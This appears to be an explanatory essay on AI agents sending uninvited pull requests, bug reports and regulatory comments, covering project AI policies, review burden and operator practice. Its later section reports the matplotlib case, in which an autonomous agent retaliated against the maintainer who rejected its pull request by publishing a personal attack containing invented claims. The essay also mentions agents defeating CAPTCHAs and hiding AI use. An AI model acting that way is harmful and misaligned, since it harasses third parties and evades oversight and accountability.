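# AI agents that submit to institutions uninvited: pull requests, bug reports, public comments, petitions and standards proposals

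## What counts as an uninvited agent submission

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as opening an account or filing a form, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organization that starts it and can stop it. Agents now send code changes and bug reports to open-source software projects, comments and petitions to governments, and proposals to standards organizations. These institutions take contributions from the public, but they wrote their procedures for people, and many have never decided whether agents may use them. An agent's submission is uninvited if the receiving institution forbids agents to use the process or has no rule about whether they may.

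The documented cases vary widely in how much a human did. At one end, agents work with little or no supervision, like the one that sent a code change to the plotting library matplotlib. At the other, companies run campaigns of AI-written text, like the one that sent comments to the South Coast air quality regulator in California. The two kinds raise different questions, so each case below is labeled with its kind.

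### Three open procedures

A pull request is a proposed change to a software project. As GitHub's *About pull requests* explains, a contributor copies the project's code, changes the copy, and asks to merge the changes into the original. Automated tests run, reviewers comment line by line, and the contributor revises. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept changes, then merges or closes the request. On most public projects anyone with an account may take part, but the project owes them very little. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) notes that an open-source licence guarantees users the freedom to inspect, modify and redistribute the code. The licence doesn't give anyone a right to a review. Contributors rely instead on a custom that *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes as an implicit social contract, in which contributors make their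 changes easy to review and reviewers give scarce attention in return.

A vulnerability report tells the makers of a piece of software about a flaw that an attacker could use. Reporters normally send it privately, since a public report would reach attackers before a fix exists. *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, from CERT/CC, a centre that mediates between the parties, describes the ideal course. The reporter contacts the maker, who verifies the flaw and acknowledges the report. The two agree on a publication date, the reporter may test the fix, and both publish on the same day. Anyone who finds a flaw may report it, from a paying user to a researcher with no tie to the project. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, recommends that maintainers acknowledge a report within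 a day or two, give an assessment with reasons, credit the reporter, and agree on a period of secrecy, for which 90 days is the longest common default. The guide reminds maintainers that "the human on the other side is, well, a human", so its recommendations were written with a person in mind.

US federal agencies make most of their regulations through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, collects comments in a public file called a docket, and then issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Section 553 of the statute, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, allows "interested persons" to submit "written data, views, or arguments" and to petition for a new rule or the repeal of an old one. Agencies owe commenters a much heavier duty than exists in the other two procedures. Courts have required agencies to show that they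 considered and answered any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises on administrative procedure. Under the statute, a person "includes" individuals, partnerships, corporations, associations and other organizations. That covers an AI agent's operator, whether an individual or a company, but the list does not mention software.

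### Mandate and admission

An agent that submits something needs two permissions from different parties. The first is a mandate, the instruction or permission from its operator or from the people it claims to speak for. The second is admission, the receiving institution's permission for agents to take part. An agent can have either one without the other. The examples below pair imagined agents with real project policies, all collected by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*.

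| Mandate | Admission | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An operator tells an agent to send a bug fix to Plate, a text-editing toolkit whose maintainers call AI pull requests "first-class citizens" and publish instructions for agents. |
| Yes | No | An operator gives an agent the same errand at Zed, a code editor whose maintainers refuse contributions from autonomous agents. |
| No | Yes | An agent with orders to repair only its operator's private copy of Plate sends the repair to Plate's maintainers as well. |
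| No | No | An agent with orders to summarize the open bug reports of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, opens a pull request there, although the maintainers ask fully autonomous agents to stay away. |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. The agent at Zed did exactly what its operator wanted. Anybody checking whether it followed instructions would find no fault, and a more obedient agent would have done the same. But the operator had no right to give away the maintainers' time, so the agent had a full mandate from its operator without admission from the maintainers.

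Most institutions have neither admitted nor refused agents. Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular code repositories on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about one in eight. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organizations, and counted 26 rules against autonomous agents among the resulting 281 policies.

There is a fair case that agents may submit to a project that has no stated rule about them. Open-source projects have always taken unsolicited patches from strangers, and a maintainer who dislikes a patch can close it. But that practice began when every stranger was a person who could answer questions about the work. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of the AI rules of 209 projects, argues that accountability becomes "unassignable" when no human directed the particular submission. It recommends that each project state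 whether agents may submit and on what terms. It suggests that a worried project either require a human operator who accepts responsibility or reject fully autonomous submissions outright.

An institution's silence is better understood as not having answered yet. An uninvited submission to a silent project may turn out to be welcome, and it is less serious than one sent despite a refusal. Institutions can also change their answers, as Hora and colleagues found with NetBox, a project whose maintainers removed a ban on AI-generated pull requests and wrote guidance for coding agents.

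### Three things it is not

An AI-assisted submission is one that a person wrote with AI help, read, and stands behind. Many institutions that turn agents away accept these. Hora and colleagues found that 83.3% of the policies in their sample permit or encourage AI in code contributions. The maintainers of rust-analyzer, a tool for programmers, explicitly allow contributors to use AI but not to have autonomous agents open pull requests or bug reports. Rulemaking law seems to allow AI-assisted comments too. The Brookings essay *Robotic rulemaking*, written in the first months of ChatGPT, points out that the statute requires only that the commenter be a "person", whoever or whatever drafted the text. A comment that an agent wrote and filed with nobody behind it is a harder case. The Administrative Conference noted in 2021 that the phrase "interested persons" could raise legal issues for machine-written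 comments.

Research often doesn't separate autonomous agents from people using AI tools. The Administrative Conference defines computer-generated comments by the origin of their content, so its category includes both comments a citizen writes with a chatbot and comments an agent submits on its own. Rahman and colleagues use "AI-authored" for any pull request that reviewers perceive as substantially machine-made, whatever the degree of human supervision, because reviewers rarely know how each line was produced. Much of the evidence on "AI submissions" is therefore about people using tools. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026), a maintainer of the database engine Apache DataFusion, complains of the "meat proxy", a contributor who appears to paste a reviewer's questions into an AI tool and send back the output unedited. This case falls between the two, because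 a human makes the submission but nobody takes responsibility for the work.

False attribution is the filing of a submission in the name of a real person who did not agree to it. It can happen without AI. Brookings recounts that in the Federal Communications Commission's rulemaking on net neutrality, which came before today's chatbots, millions of comments claimed to be from people who did not exist or had not sent them. An agent that files under its own label does not commit false attribution, even if its submission is unwelcome. An agent that files in someone else's name without their agreement lacks that person's authorization, and an instruction from its operator cannot replace it.

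An uninvited submission uses a channel that the institution keeps open to the public, which makes it different from breaking into a closed system. In 2026 GitHub gave projects settings to switch off pull requests or limit them to existing collaborators. An agent that used a stolen password to get round such a setting would be an intruder, and the question of whether to admit its submission would hardly arise. Some cases are borderline. Regulations.gov, the site where most federal agencies collect comments, has used a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let humans through and stop software. It has also offered organizations a separate channel for filing comments in bulk, with a key and rate limits. An agent that solves the puzzle to post a comment has defeated a control meant to keep software out, so it is closer to an intruder than to an uninvited submitter.

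### Why the effort of submitting mattered

Open procedures have long depended on submissions taking effort, though no rule said so. Preparing a patch or a technical comment took hours, and many people who thought of doing it never did. Robles and German describe this effort as both a filter and a signal. It kept the number of submissions down, and it let a maintainer infer that somebody had put in enough work to make a change plausible, and that a newcomer who had taken that trouble might be worth teaching even if the first patch was weak.

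Agents remove the effort of making a submission but not the effort of reviewing it. They can also write the description, the tests and the replies to a reviewer's questions, so these are no longer reliable signs of a contributor's commitment. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) note that agents now open pull requests on their own, and that the number maintainers flag as "AI slop", their term for low-value AI-generated work, has grown steeply since mid-2025. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, write that agentic programming has removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" that used to limit low-effort contributions. Of the 42 projects in Robles and German's sample that prohibit AI contributions, 34 give the burden on maintainers as a reason. Lamb reports that some contributors sent ten or more pull requests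 in a single day, and that established contributors waited weeks while reviewers spent their time on newcomers. Lamb is mostly describing people who use AI tools, and an unattended agent would reduce the sender's effort further.

Suppose the maintainers of a small project have ten hours a week to review pull requests, and each one takes half an hour. They receive twenty a week, of which eight are worth accepting. Agents then submit another forty a week, bringing the total to sixty, and four of those forty are worth accepting. The maintainers review pull requests in the order they arrive, with good and bad evenly mixed.

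| Invented figures, per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions received | 20 | 60 |
| Hours of review needed | 10 | 30 |
| Hours of review available | 10 | 10 |
| Submissions left unread | 0 | 40 |
| Good submissions received | 8 | 12 |
| Good submissions accepted | 8 | 4 |

The project receives more good work than before but accepts half as much. After four weeks, 160 submissions are unread, which is eight weeks of work. If the maintainers first looked at each submission for five minutes, that would take five hours a week and leave time for ten full reviews. They would accept ten submissions a week if the quick look always picked out good ones, which is more than before the agents came, but only two if it did no better than chance. So the harm depends heavily on how quickly a reviewer can tell good submissions from bad.

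How much work a submission leaves for the reviewer depends partly on its kind. Tests can catch much broken code, but a report of a nonexistent bug looks real until somebody spends time trying to reproduce it. Robles and German found several projects, including NumPy and SciPy, whose maintainers permit AI-written code if contributors disclose it but prohibit AI-written bug reports. The work also depends on what the sender has done beforehand. The 239 practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues did not consider AI authorship in itself a reason to reject a submission. They wanted a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code once it was merged, and reviewers had to supply whatever was missing.

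Review may not stay slow. Researchers are already building agents to review code, and if those worked well enough, the hours in the table would shrink. Robles and German accept AI for sorting and testing but hold that a person should still decide what goes in. Under that rule, every acceptance would still take some human time.

Federal agencies have less freedom than software projects to dismiss submissions, because an official cannot set aside a significant comment unread the way a maintainer can close a pull request. Agency staff have handled mass campaigns partly with software that groups similarly worded comments. Brookings expected AI to strain those tools, since it can word one argument in thousands of ways, and each version may look like a new comment that somebody has to read.

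## What an agent and its operator should do before and after submitting

An operator who takes these steps in order can spare reviewers most of the extra work that agents cause. Any of the early steps may show that there is nothing to send.

1. Read the rules of the institution and of the platform it uses.
2. Work out what kind of rule applies, and stop if it excludes the submission.
3. Search for duplicates and for work somebody has already taken on.
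4. Reproduce the problem and test the fix.
5. Have a person read everything and decide whether to send it.
6. Disclose what the agent did.
7. Send one submission and wait for the response.
8. Have a person answer the reviewers' questions.
9. Accept a refusal, and keep the agent from trying again.

An agent can do the reading, searching and testing. Unless the institution allows agents to submit, a person has to review the result, send it and take responsibility for it.

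### Finding the rules

Rules about AI are often scattered. A software project may have a contribution guide, a separate AI policy, a security policy for vulnerability reports and a file of instructions for coding agents. Labels on individual issues can also restrict AI use. The maintainers of LLVM, a collection of compiler tools, forbid using AI on issues labeled "good first issue" because they reserve these for newcomers to learn from. For a proposed regulation, the operator should read the agency's instructions to commenters and the terms of the website that collects the comments.

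An agent that searches a project's documentation for the word "AI" can easily miss a rule. *AI Coding Assistants*, the Linux kernel's guidance for AI tools, requires an assistant to read the whole process documentation before it starts and warns against relying on "isolated parts found by keyword search".

A project that publishes an instruction file for agents may still refuse their submissions. The maintainers of Apache DataFusion publish a file with the formatting and checking commands that an agent must run before it commits a change, but they refuse pull requests from fully autonomous agents.

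The site that hosts a project can have its own rules. In July 2026 the members of Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts open-source code, voted 358 to 144 to change its terms of use and prohibit "vibe-coded" projects, meaning projects written largely by AI. The change concerns which projects Codeberg will host, so it is narrower than the ban on AI-generated contributions that Raskin and colleagues describe. A maintainer there who accepts some AI-written patches is unlikely to be affected. But the uses that Codeberg says may no longer be welcome include projects that agents create autonomously and AI contributions that users send against a project's own policy. An operator whose agent ignores a project's rule on Codeberg could therefore be in trouble with the host as well.

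SourceHut (2026), another code host, announced in August that it would also change its terms, after its users debated limiting or prohibiting generative AI. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, objects to Codeberg's decision, arguing that a code host should be predictable and reasonably neutral toward the software it carries. An operator who shares that objection still has to follow the terms or use another host.

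### Sorting the rules

The rules fall into five kinds. Projects often combine several of them, and the operator then has to satisfy them all.

| Kind of rule | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Forbids AI-written content | Send nothing, even through its operator |
| Requires an accountable human | Prepare a draft that a person reviews and sends |
| Requires disclosure | Keep a record of its part, so that the sender can report it |
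| Admits agents | Submit by itself, within the stated terms |
| Silent | Prepare a draft, but not send it alone, for reasons given below |

Gentoo, a version of Linux, has one of the broadest bans on AI contributions. In April 2024 its council voted unanimously to forbid "any content that has been created with the assistance of" language-processing AI tools, as Górny announced to the project's developers. That wording covers AI-assisted submissions as well as autonomous ones, so an operator can't comply by carefully reviewing an agent's work. The council can revisit the ban if someone makes the case for a tool that raises no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

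Under their *AI Policy*, the maintainers of the compiler collection GCC decline AI-written contributions that are legally significant, roughly those substantial enough for copyright to matter. They may accept AI-written test cases and legally insignificant changes. They also let people use AI to find bugs, provided they don't pass on the output "verbatim without due consideration". The maintainers will review the policy by the start of 2027, so an operator should check the current version.

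Some bans rest on concerns that apply even to a flawless patch. In *AI generated content in the Godot Game Engine codebase*, a Godot maintainer opposes AI-written code partly because its legal status is unsettled and it might turn out not to be copyrightable.

More commonly, maintainers accept AI-written work but insist that a person take responsibility for it. Apache DataFusion's contributor guide is typical. The project's maintainers "do not accept contributions from fully autonomous agents or unreviewed 'AI dumps'", but they welcome AI-assisted work that has "meaningful, task-specific human supervision". An operator can therefore often satisfy a ban on autonomous agents by reviewing the work and submitting it themselves.

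LLVM's maintainers require "a human in the loop" and ban agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. These rules cover design proposals, security reports and review comments as well as code. *Automated Code and AI*, the policy of the Python data library Ibis, also forbids agents to submit pull requests without human review. It asks contributors not to let language models speak for them, even in pull request descriptions, except to translate or correct grammar. The kernel developers' rule is that the assistant "must never send anything itself".

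Disclosure rules vary. Fedora, a version of Linux, requires contributors to disclose AI use when it accounts for a significant part of the work (Brooks, 2025, *AI-Assisted Contributions Policy*). The database company InfluxData does not require disclosure every time, but its maintainers may ask where code came from and how the contributor checked it. An unofficial draft of the Apache Software Foundation's *Policy recommendations* leaves the form of disclosure to each of the foundation's projects, so an operator can't assume that one Apache project's custom holds at another.

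Maintainers sometimes admit only one particular agent. LLVM's ban has a single exception, a bot that uses language models to help maintain one set of build files. The project's council approved the exception after reading a public proposal.

### Checking that the work is worth sending

The agent should search open and closed bug reports, pull requests and design discussions, including those that describe its finding in different words. It should look for duplicates, anyone already working on the problem, and plans that would make the fix pointless. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes a run of patches to the part of DataFusion that plans nested queries. Different contributors each added a special case for a new query, and each patch led to bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the patches and began work on a general design, which an agent that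 read only the code would not have known about.

The kernel developers give AI assistants instructions for testing because, they say, maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". For any bug that is not trivial, an assistant must try to write a reproducer, a small program or set of steps that triggers the fault, and must stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, since the developers hold that an assistant able to find a bug can nearly always repair it. It must check the fix against the reproducer or repeat the full analysis, and discard any fix that fails. If it could not build or test something, it must say so.

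The operator should supply the computing capacity needed to test what its agent submits. On some days in autumn 2026, AI-generated pull requests kept test jobs at DataFusion waiting for more than seven hours. The maintainers responded by running contributors' tests in the contributors' own copies of the project, which used the contributors' computing allowance.

A correct change can still be too hard to check. One pull request to DataFusion initially had more than 1,200 lines of code and tests. Lamb asked for tests that a human could follow, and the version the maintainers merged had 191 lines. An operator can ask an agent to simplify a change in this way before submitting it.

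### What human review means

A person who merely forwards an agent's work has not reviewed it. For example, the maintainers of Icechunk, a storage system for scientific data, reject a contributor who writes "I pointed an agent at the issue and here are the changes". They accept one who had an agent write the first draft, then reviewed it thoroughly and understands how it works, even though the agent may have written the same code in both cases.

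LLVM's maintainers expect contributors to read all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to read it, and to be able to answer questions about it. Operators can check whether they meet this standard by asking themselves if they could explain the change to a reviewer without going back to the agent. Reviewing this carefully limits how much anyone can send. Lamb mentions an account that opened twelve pull requests at DataFusion in under three hours, which leaves less than fifteen minutes for each.

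The person also has to make any legal certification. Contributors to Linux and GCC add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the work under the Developer Certificate of Origin. Both projects allow only humans to add that line. An agent that adds it in its operator's name is making a legal statement that only the operator can make.

### Disclosing the agent's part

Reviewers use disclosure of AI use to plan their work. One participant on the Linux kernel mailing list wrote that disclosure determines how to review a patch and what priority to give it, and another agreed. LLVM's maintainers say their AI labels exist to help reviewers, not to record which parts of the software AI wrote.

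The Linux kernel developers have changed their minds about how contributors should disclose AI help. At a summit in 2025 they agreed that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), and they later introduced an "Assisted-by" line for patches made with AI help. The kernel guidance still called for that line in September 2026, but in October developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the reasons. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming version carried the line, although developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, and others deliberately ignored it.

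By early November the line was gone from the kernel's guidance for AI assistants, but the maintainers still want the information. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post hostile to the change, quotes a report that they want contributors to use the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, to explain how they made a patch. The post objects that nobody will later be able to trace a defect to AI-written code. That is a real loss, because the cover letter is not part of the permanent change record. An operator's duty to disclose is much the same as before, but the disclosure now belongs in the cover letter.

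Maintainers may ignore a submission because its sender disclosed AI use. In the same mailing-list discussion, a developer asked whether maintainers wanted the information for that purpose. In the sample that Raskin and colleagues studied, contributors disclosed AI use in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. But hiding AI use harms other contributors as well as reviewers. Codeberg reports that some people instruct their models to hide signs of AI use, and that others who worked by hand now face accusations of using AI. If maintainers ignore a patch because of its disclosure, the operator loses only that patch and the maintainers spend very little time on it.

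### After sending

In *Open Source Maintainership in an LLM world*, Wiles (2026) advises a project's new contributors not to "open a million things". One submission is enough to learn whether the maintainers want more. At DataFusion, contributors without the right to change the code themselves may have at most three finished pull requests open at once, so an agent should count the ones its operator already has open before preparing another.

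The operator has to remain available to answer reviewers' questions. LLVM's maintainers write that passing their feedback to a language model "doesn't help anyone grow". DataFusion's maintainers now close pull requests from people who submit many of them much sooner if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output. An agent can help the operator look up an answer, but the operator should understand the answer and write the reply.

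A maintainer who refuses a contribution may be open to a better version. When LLVM's maintainers judge that a contribution breaks their AI policy, they post a standard reply asking for more justification. The contributor can then make the change smaller or more useful, and if that fails, the maintainers can have moderators lock the conversation. In other projects, a maintainer may close a pull request without comment, and the operator should treat that as an answer too.

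An agent that accepts a refusal does not reopen the request, resubmit it from another account or argue about it in public. One agent did argue in public after a matplotlib maintainer closed its pull request. The operator should also record the refusal where the agent will find it. Otherwise, in a new session with no memory of the first, the agent may find the same bug and send the same patch.

### When a project has no rule

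Most projects have no AI policy. Some people would take that as permission for agents to submit, because maintainers who leave a channel open could have restricted it. On this view, reviewers should judge only the work, because users benefit from a correct fix whoever or whatever wrote it.

Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, came close to this position in October 2026. Linuxiac quotes him rejecting "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". But his argument does not extend to agents that work alone. He wants developers to understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and an unsupervised agent's submission may have no developer who understands it.

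The opposing view is that open channels depended on human effort, so maintainers who said nothing about agents never agreed to review agents' work. LLVM's history supports this. In *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, LLVM's developers recall that they had always received nuisance contributions but "made do without a formal policy" until language models increased the number during 2025. They had been silent because the problem was small. Lamb felt that a newcomer who had made the effort to learn the project was owed a review, and it is hard to see why someone who gave an agent a short prompt should be owed one too.

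Judging only the work also takes time, because somebody has to read it first. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes closing three AI-written pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. The changes were correct and harmless, but the sender had no known connection with the project, and its code was full of more important unfinished work. Neil concluded that the changes served the sender's public profile. Neil concedes that closing them may have been unreasonable, but the case shows that a submission can be correct and still not be worth a maintainer's attention. LLVM's maintainers call such contributions "extractive" when reviewing them takes more effort than they are worth to the project.

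AI-generated work can also be redundant. Andrew, a DataFusion developer, argued on a mailing list in January 2026 that when contributors don't understand their generated code, reviewers would be more efficient using the AI tools directly. If a maintainer could get the same patch from the same model, the agent has contributed little beyond the idea of looking into the issue.

Defenders of open submission can fairly reply that people send trivial and misguided patches too, and Lamb acknowledges that the faults he sees in AI-generated code are common in entirely human work. An agent's submission can also be easier to check than a person's. LLVM's maintainers cite a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that verifies compiler optimizations, as an example of strong evidence of correctness. If the objection is that submissions take too much effort to review, it should not apply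 to one that is well proven and easy to check.

That reply gives maintainers a reason to accept good work from agents, but it doesn't entitle an operator to decide for them that they should review it. The scale is also different, because an operator can direct an agent at hundreds of projects while each maintainer sees only one of the submissions. Lamb reports that some accounts had submitted more than 500 pull requests. Silence should therefore not count as permission for an agent to submit alone.

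If a project doesn't say whether it accepts agents' work, the operator can ask. Autoware Foundation's *AI contribution policy*, which covers a family of self-driving software projects, exempts automation that the project has approved and tells people to propose any new automation to the maintainers before deploying it. LLVM's build-file bot gained approval the same way. Wikipedia has an approval process for bots, and Anthropic's OSS-Scanner is an opt-in channel for vulnerability reports.

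If every agent asked every project for permission, the questions would overwhelm maintainers. The operator should therefore ask personally, once per project, and say what kind of changes the agent would send, how many, and who would be responsible for them. They should treat no reply as a refusal. An operator who reviews a particular change and takes responsibility for it doesn't need to ask, because that is an AI-assisted submission, which a project with no AI rule can treat like any other patch. The operator should also verify any serious vulnerability and report it privately, in their own name, without waiting for permission.

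### What Anthropic's guidance implies

If an operator has never thought about the maintainers, much depends on how the developer has taught the model to treat outsiders. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and judgment the company wants its Claude models to have. It distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should act on from others whose interests Claude should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. A maintainer who receives a pull request belongs to the second group, because they don't give Claude instructions but do have an interest in how they spend their time.

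Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, so that Claude can act well in situations "that such rules might fail to anticipate". An uninvited submission to a project with no stated policy on them is a fair example. This approach gives Claude a reason to consider the time a review takes, even if its operator has not mentioned it, but does not set a fixed procedure. Claude could reasonably conclude that one small, tested fix justifies ten minutes of a maintainer's time.

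That is a weakness here, because the harm comes mostly from the number of submissions. Thousands of agents could each make a defensible decision and together overwhelm a project, and none of them can see what the others are sending. It would be better to have a plain rule that an agent sends nothing to an outside institution without a person's approval unless that institution allows agents. Anthropic could put this rule in the supplementary guidelines that, according to its summary of the constitution, it may give Claude on specific matters, including cybersecurity requests and tool integrations.

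### One instruction, three projects

Lamb gives "find and fix bugs in open source projects" as an example of a prompt that is not obviously malicious but has seriously bad effects. It doesn't specify which projects to work on, how many fixes to make, whether to send them, or who will review them. An agent that receives it should ask its operator about these before sending anything. Suppose the operator names three projects, and the agent finds that all three programs crash when they open an empty file.

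The first project has a ban worded like Gentoo's. The agent finds it in the contribution guide and writes no patch, because the operator's review would not make one acceptable. It is less clear whether the operator may report the crash. They could reproduce it by hand and write the report without AI, but an AI would still have found the bug. GCC's maintainers expressly allow that, while Gentoo's wording leaves it unclear. The operator sends no patch and writes two sentences, without AI, asking the maintainers whether they would like a report.

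The second project requires human review, as LLVM does. The agent searches the issue list and finds a user's report of the crash. Nobody has taken it on, and it has no "good first issue" label. The agent writes a test that triggers the crash, fixes the code in twelve lines and confirms that the test now passes. The operator reads the change and notices that the program now treats an empty file as valid, although the project's manual specifies an error. The agent corrects this and runs the test again. The operator then writes the description, states that an agent wrote the code, and sends one pull request from their own account. If the operator had not understood the twelve lines, they should not have submitted them.

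The third project has a short contribution guide that doesn't mention AI, and its host has no rule against AI contributions. The operator has time to review this fix as carefully as the last one and sends it with the same disclosure. The maintainers can then accept or refuse it as they would any stranger's patch.

Suppose the agent then finds forty more crashes in other silent projects, and the operator wants it to send the fixes unattended. At half an hour each, the fixes would take twenty hours of maintainers' time, and the operator would need about as long to review them first. An operator who won't do that work has no good reason to expect strangers to do it. The agent should keep the fixes in its operator's private copies until the operator has reviewed them or the maintainers have been asked and have agreed to receive them.

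## Who answers for an agent's submission

To question or warn an agent's operator, a maintainer needs a way to reach them. In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked a maintainer who had rejected its code, and nobody came forward as its operator for six days.

### The matplotlib case

The plotting library matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and relies on volunteer maintainers. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, found a small speed improvement. He wrote up the problem, the solution and his speed measurements as a "good first issue" for newcomers, which took him longer than making the change would have.

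An account named crabby-rathbun, which signed its posts MJ Rathbun, submitted a pull request to Matplotlib. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) identifies the account as belonging to an agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work online. According to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (MJ Rathbun, 2026), it replaced one array function with a faster one in three files and measured a drop from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the pull request with the comment that the issue was "intended for human contributors". Matplotlib's maintainers also required a human who could demonstrate understanding of any new code, so the operator's authorization was not enough for the project to accept the agent as a contributor.

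The agent then searched Shambaugh's record and found at least seven performance changes of his that matplotlib had merged. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", which contrasted one of his speedups, of 25%, with its own, of 36%. The post claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from the web and presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post in a comment on the closed pull request. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." The agent recorded "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons in its log.

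An apology followed in a post dated the same day. The copy saved as Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* begins "I crossed a line" and concedes that maintainers set limits for good reasons and that the right response to a refusal is to ask for clarification. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post without his account or the full discussion.

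### How much a human directed it

The operator, who remains anonymous, described the project as a social experiment. The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests. The operator also told it to keep a blog, and most times it reported a comment, the operator replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The denial, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the clause "I did tell it what to say", though the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

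An instruction file called SOUL.md defined the agent's character. It opened by calling the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It prohibited being "an asshole" and leaking private information, and described everything else as "fair game". It didn't mention attacking people. The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, and the operator didn't know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

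Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | It was active for 59 hours without a long break and published the attack eight hours in. It researched and wrote faster than a person could. |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, waited six days to come forward, and gave an account nobody can verify. |
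| A human posed as an agent | 5% | No such attack was known before. One study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. |

These odds are the judgment of one well-informed person, who was also the target. The activity record is good evidence that software did the work, but it can't rule out a single short message telling the agent to retaliate, which Willison points out would be trivial to send. The agent's own files might have shown whether there was one, but the operator deleted its virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The case is best classified as probably autonomous.

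Whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent retaliated on its own matters a good deal for blame, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. Shambaugh argues that the distinction matters less than people think, since easy harassment on command and spontaneous retaliation are both bad news, which is a fair point about danger. But even in the account most favorable to the operator, the operator gave an agent a public blog and editable instructions and told it to answer critics without asking.

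### The "judge the code" defence

Whatever its tone, the agent was making the familiar argument that only the work should be judged, and Shambaugh had raised no technical objection in his comment closing the pull request. A reader of his blog added that rejecting the code for its technical faults would have avoided the quarrel.

Shambaugh replies that the issue was mainly meant to help a newcomer learn how the project works and perhaps stay. He had already done the hard part and left the rest for that purpose. If an agent finishes the task, a newcomer can no longer learn from doing it. In later discussion the maintainers also decided that the speedup was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth merging from anyone. That weakens the complaint that users lost an improvement, but it can't justify the original refusal, because it came afterwards. The refusal was justified because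 the maintainers had reserved the task for human newcomers.

The argument "judge the code" is stronger for an ordinary bug with no such reservation, but it covers only the code. Nobody can judge a blog post about a maintainer's character by running tests on it, and Shambaugh needed a person who would answer for that post.

### What fails when nobody can find the operator

In the same week, the news site Ars Technica published an article on the case with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. He objected, the site took the article down and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized and accepted responsibility. Shambaugh cites this as an example of accountability working, because everyone knew whom to blame and the people responsible had a reputation to lose.

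The Matplotlib maintainer could question only the agent, which was an unreliable source. In one comment it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop wasting time arguing with maintainers and that it had deployed itself. He didn't know whom to warn, so he published an appeal asking anyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Matplotlib could block the account, but its operator could open another, and the maintainers would have no way to connect the two. He could hardly hold anyone liable without a name.

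No model provider was in a position to intervene either. OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, and this operator switched between models from several providers, so no single provider saw everything the agent was doing.

The agent argued that its operator was not to blame, because an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. But an operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee. An operator can read every draft, withhold the password to the blog, and require approval before anything goes out. An operator can also switch the agent off at any moment, as this one eventually did.

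Some projects have since tightened their rules. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents "directly interacting with the project" as an unacceptable use of AI and warns that maintainers may ban people or report them to GitHub. The maintainers of Amsterdam, a small project, limited contributions to "identifiable human participants" who accept full responsibility, in a change titled *more CoC material to avoid matplotlib-style shenanigans*. Neither rule gives maintainers a way to find out who is behind an account.

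It is unclear how common such attacks are. In November 2026 the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking on social media whether anyone was collecting examples, and he linked to Shambaugh's account (Matias, 2026).

### Four ways to tie an agent to a person

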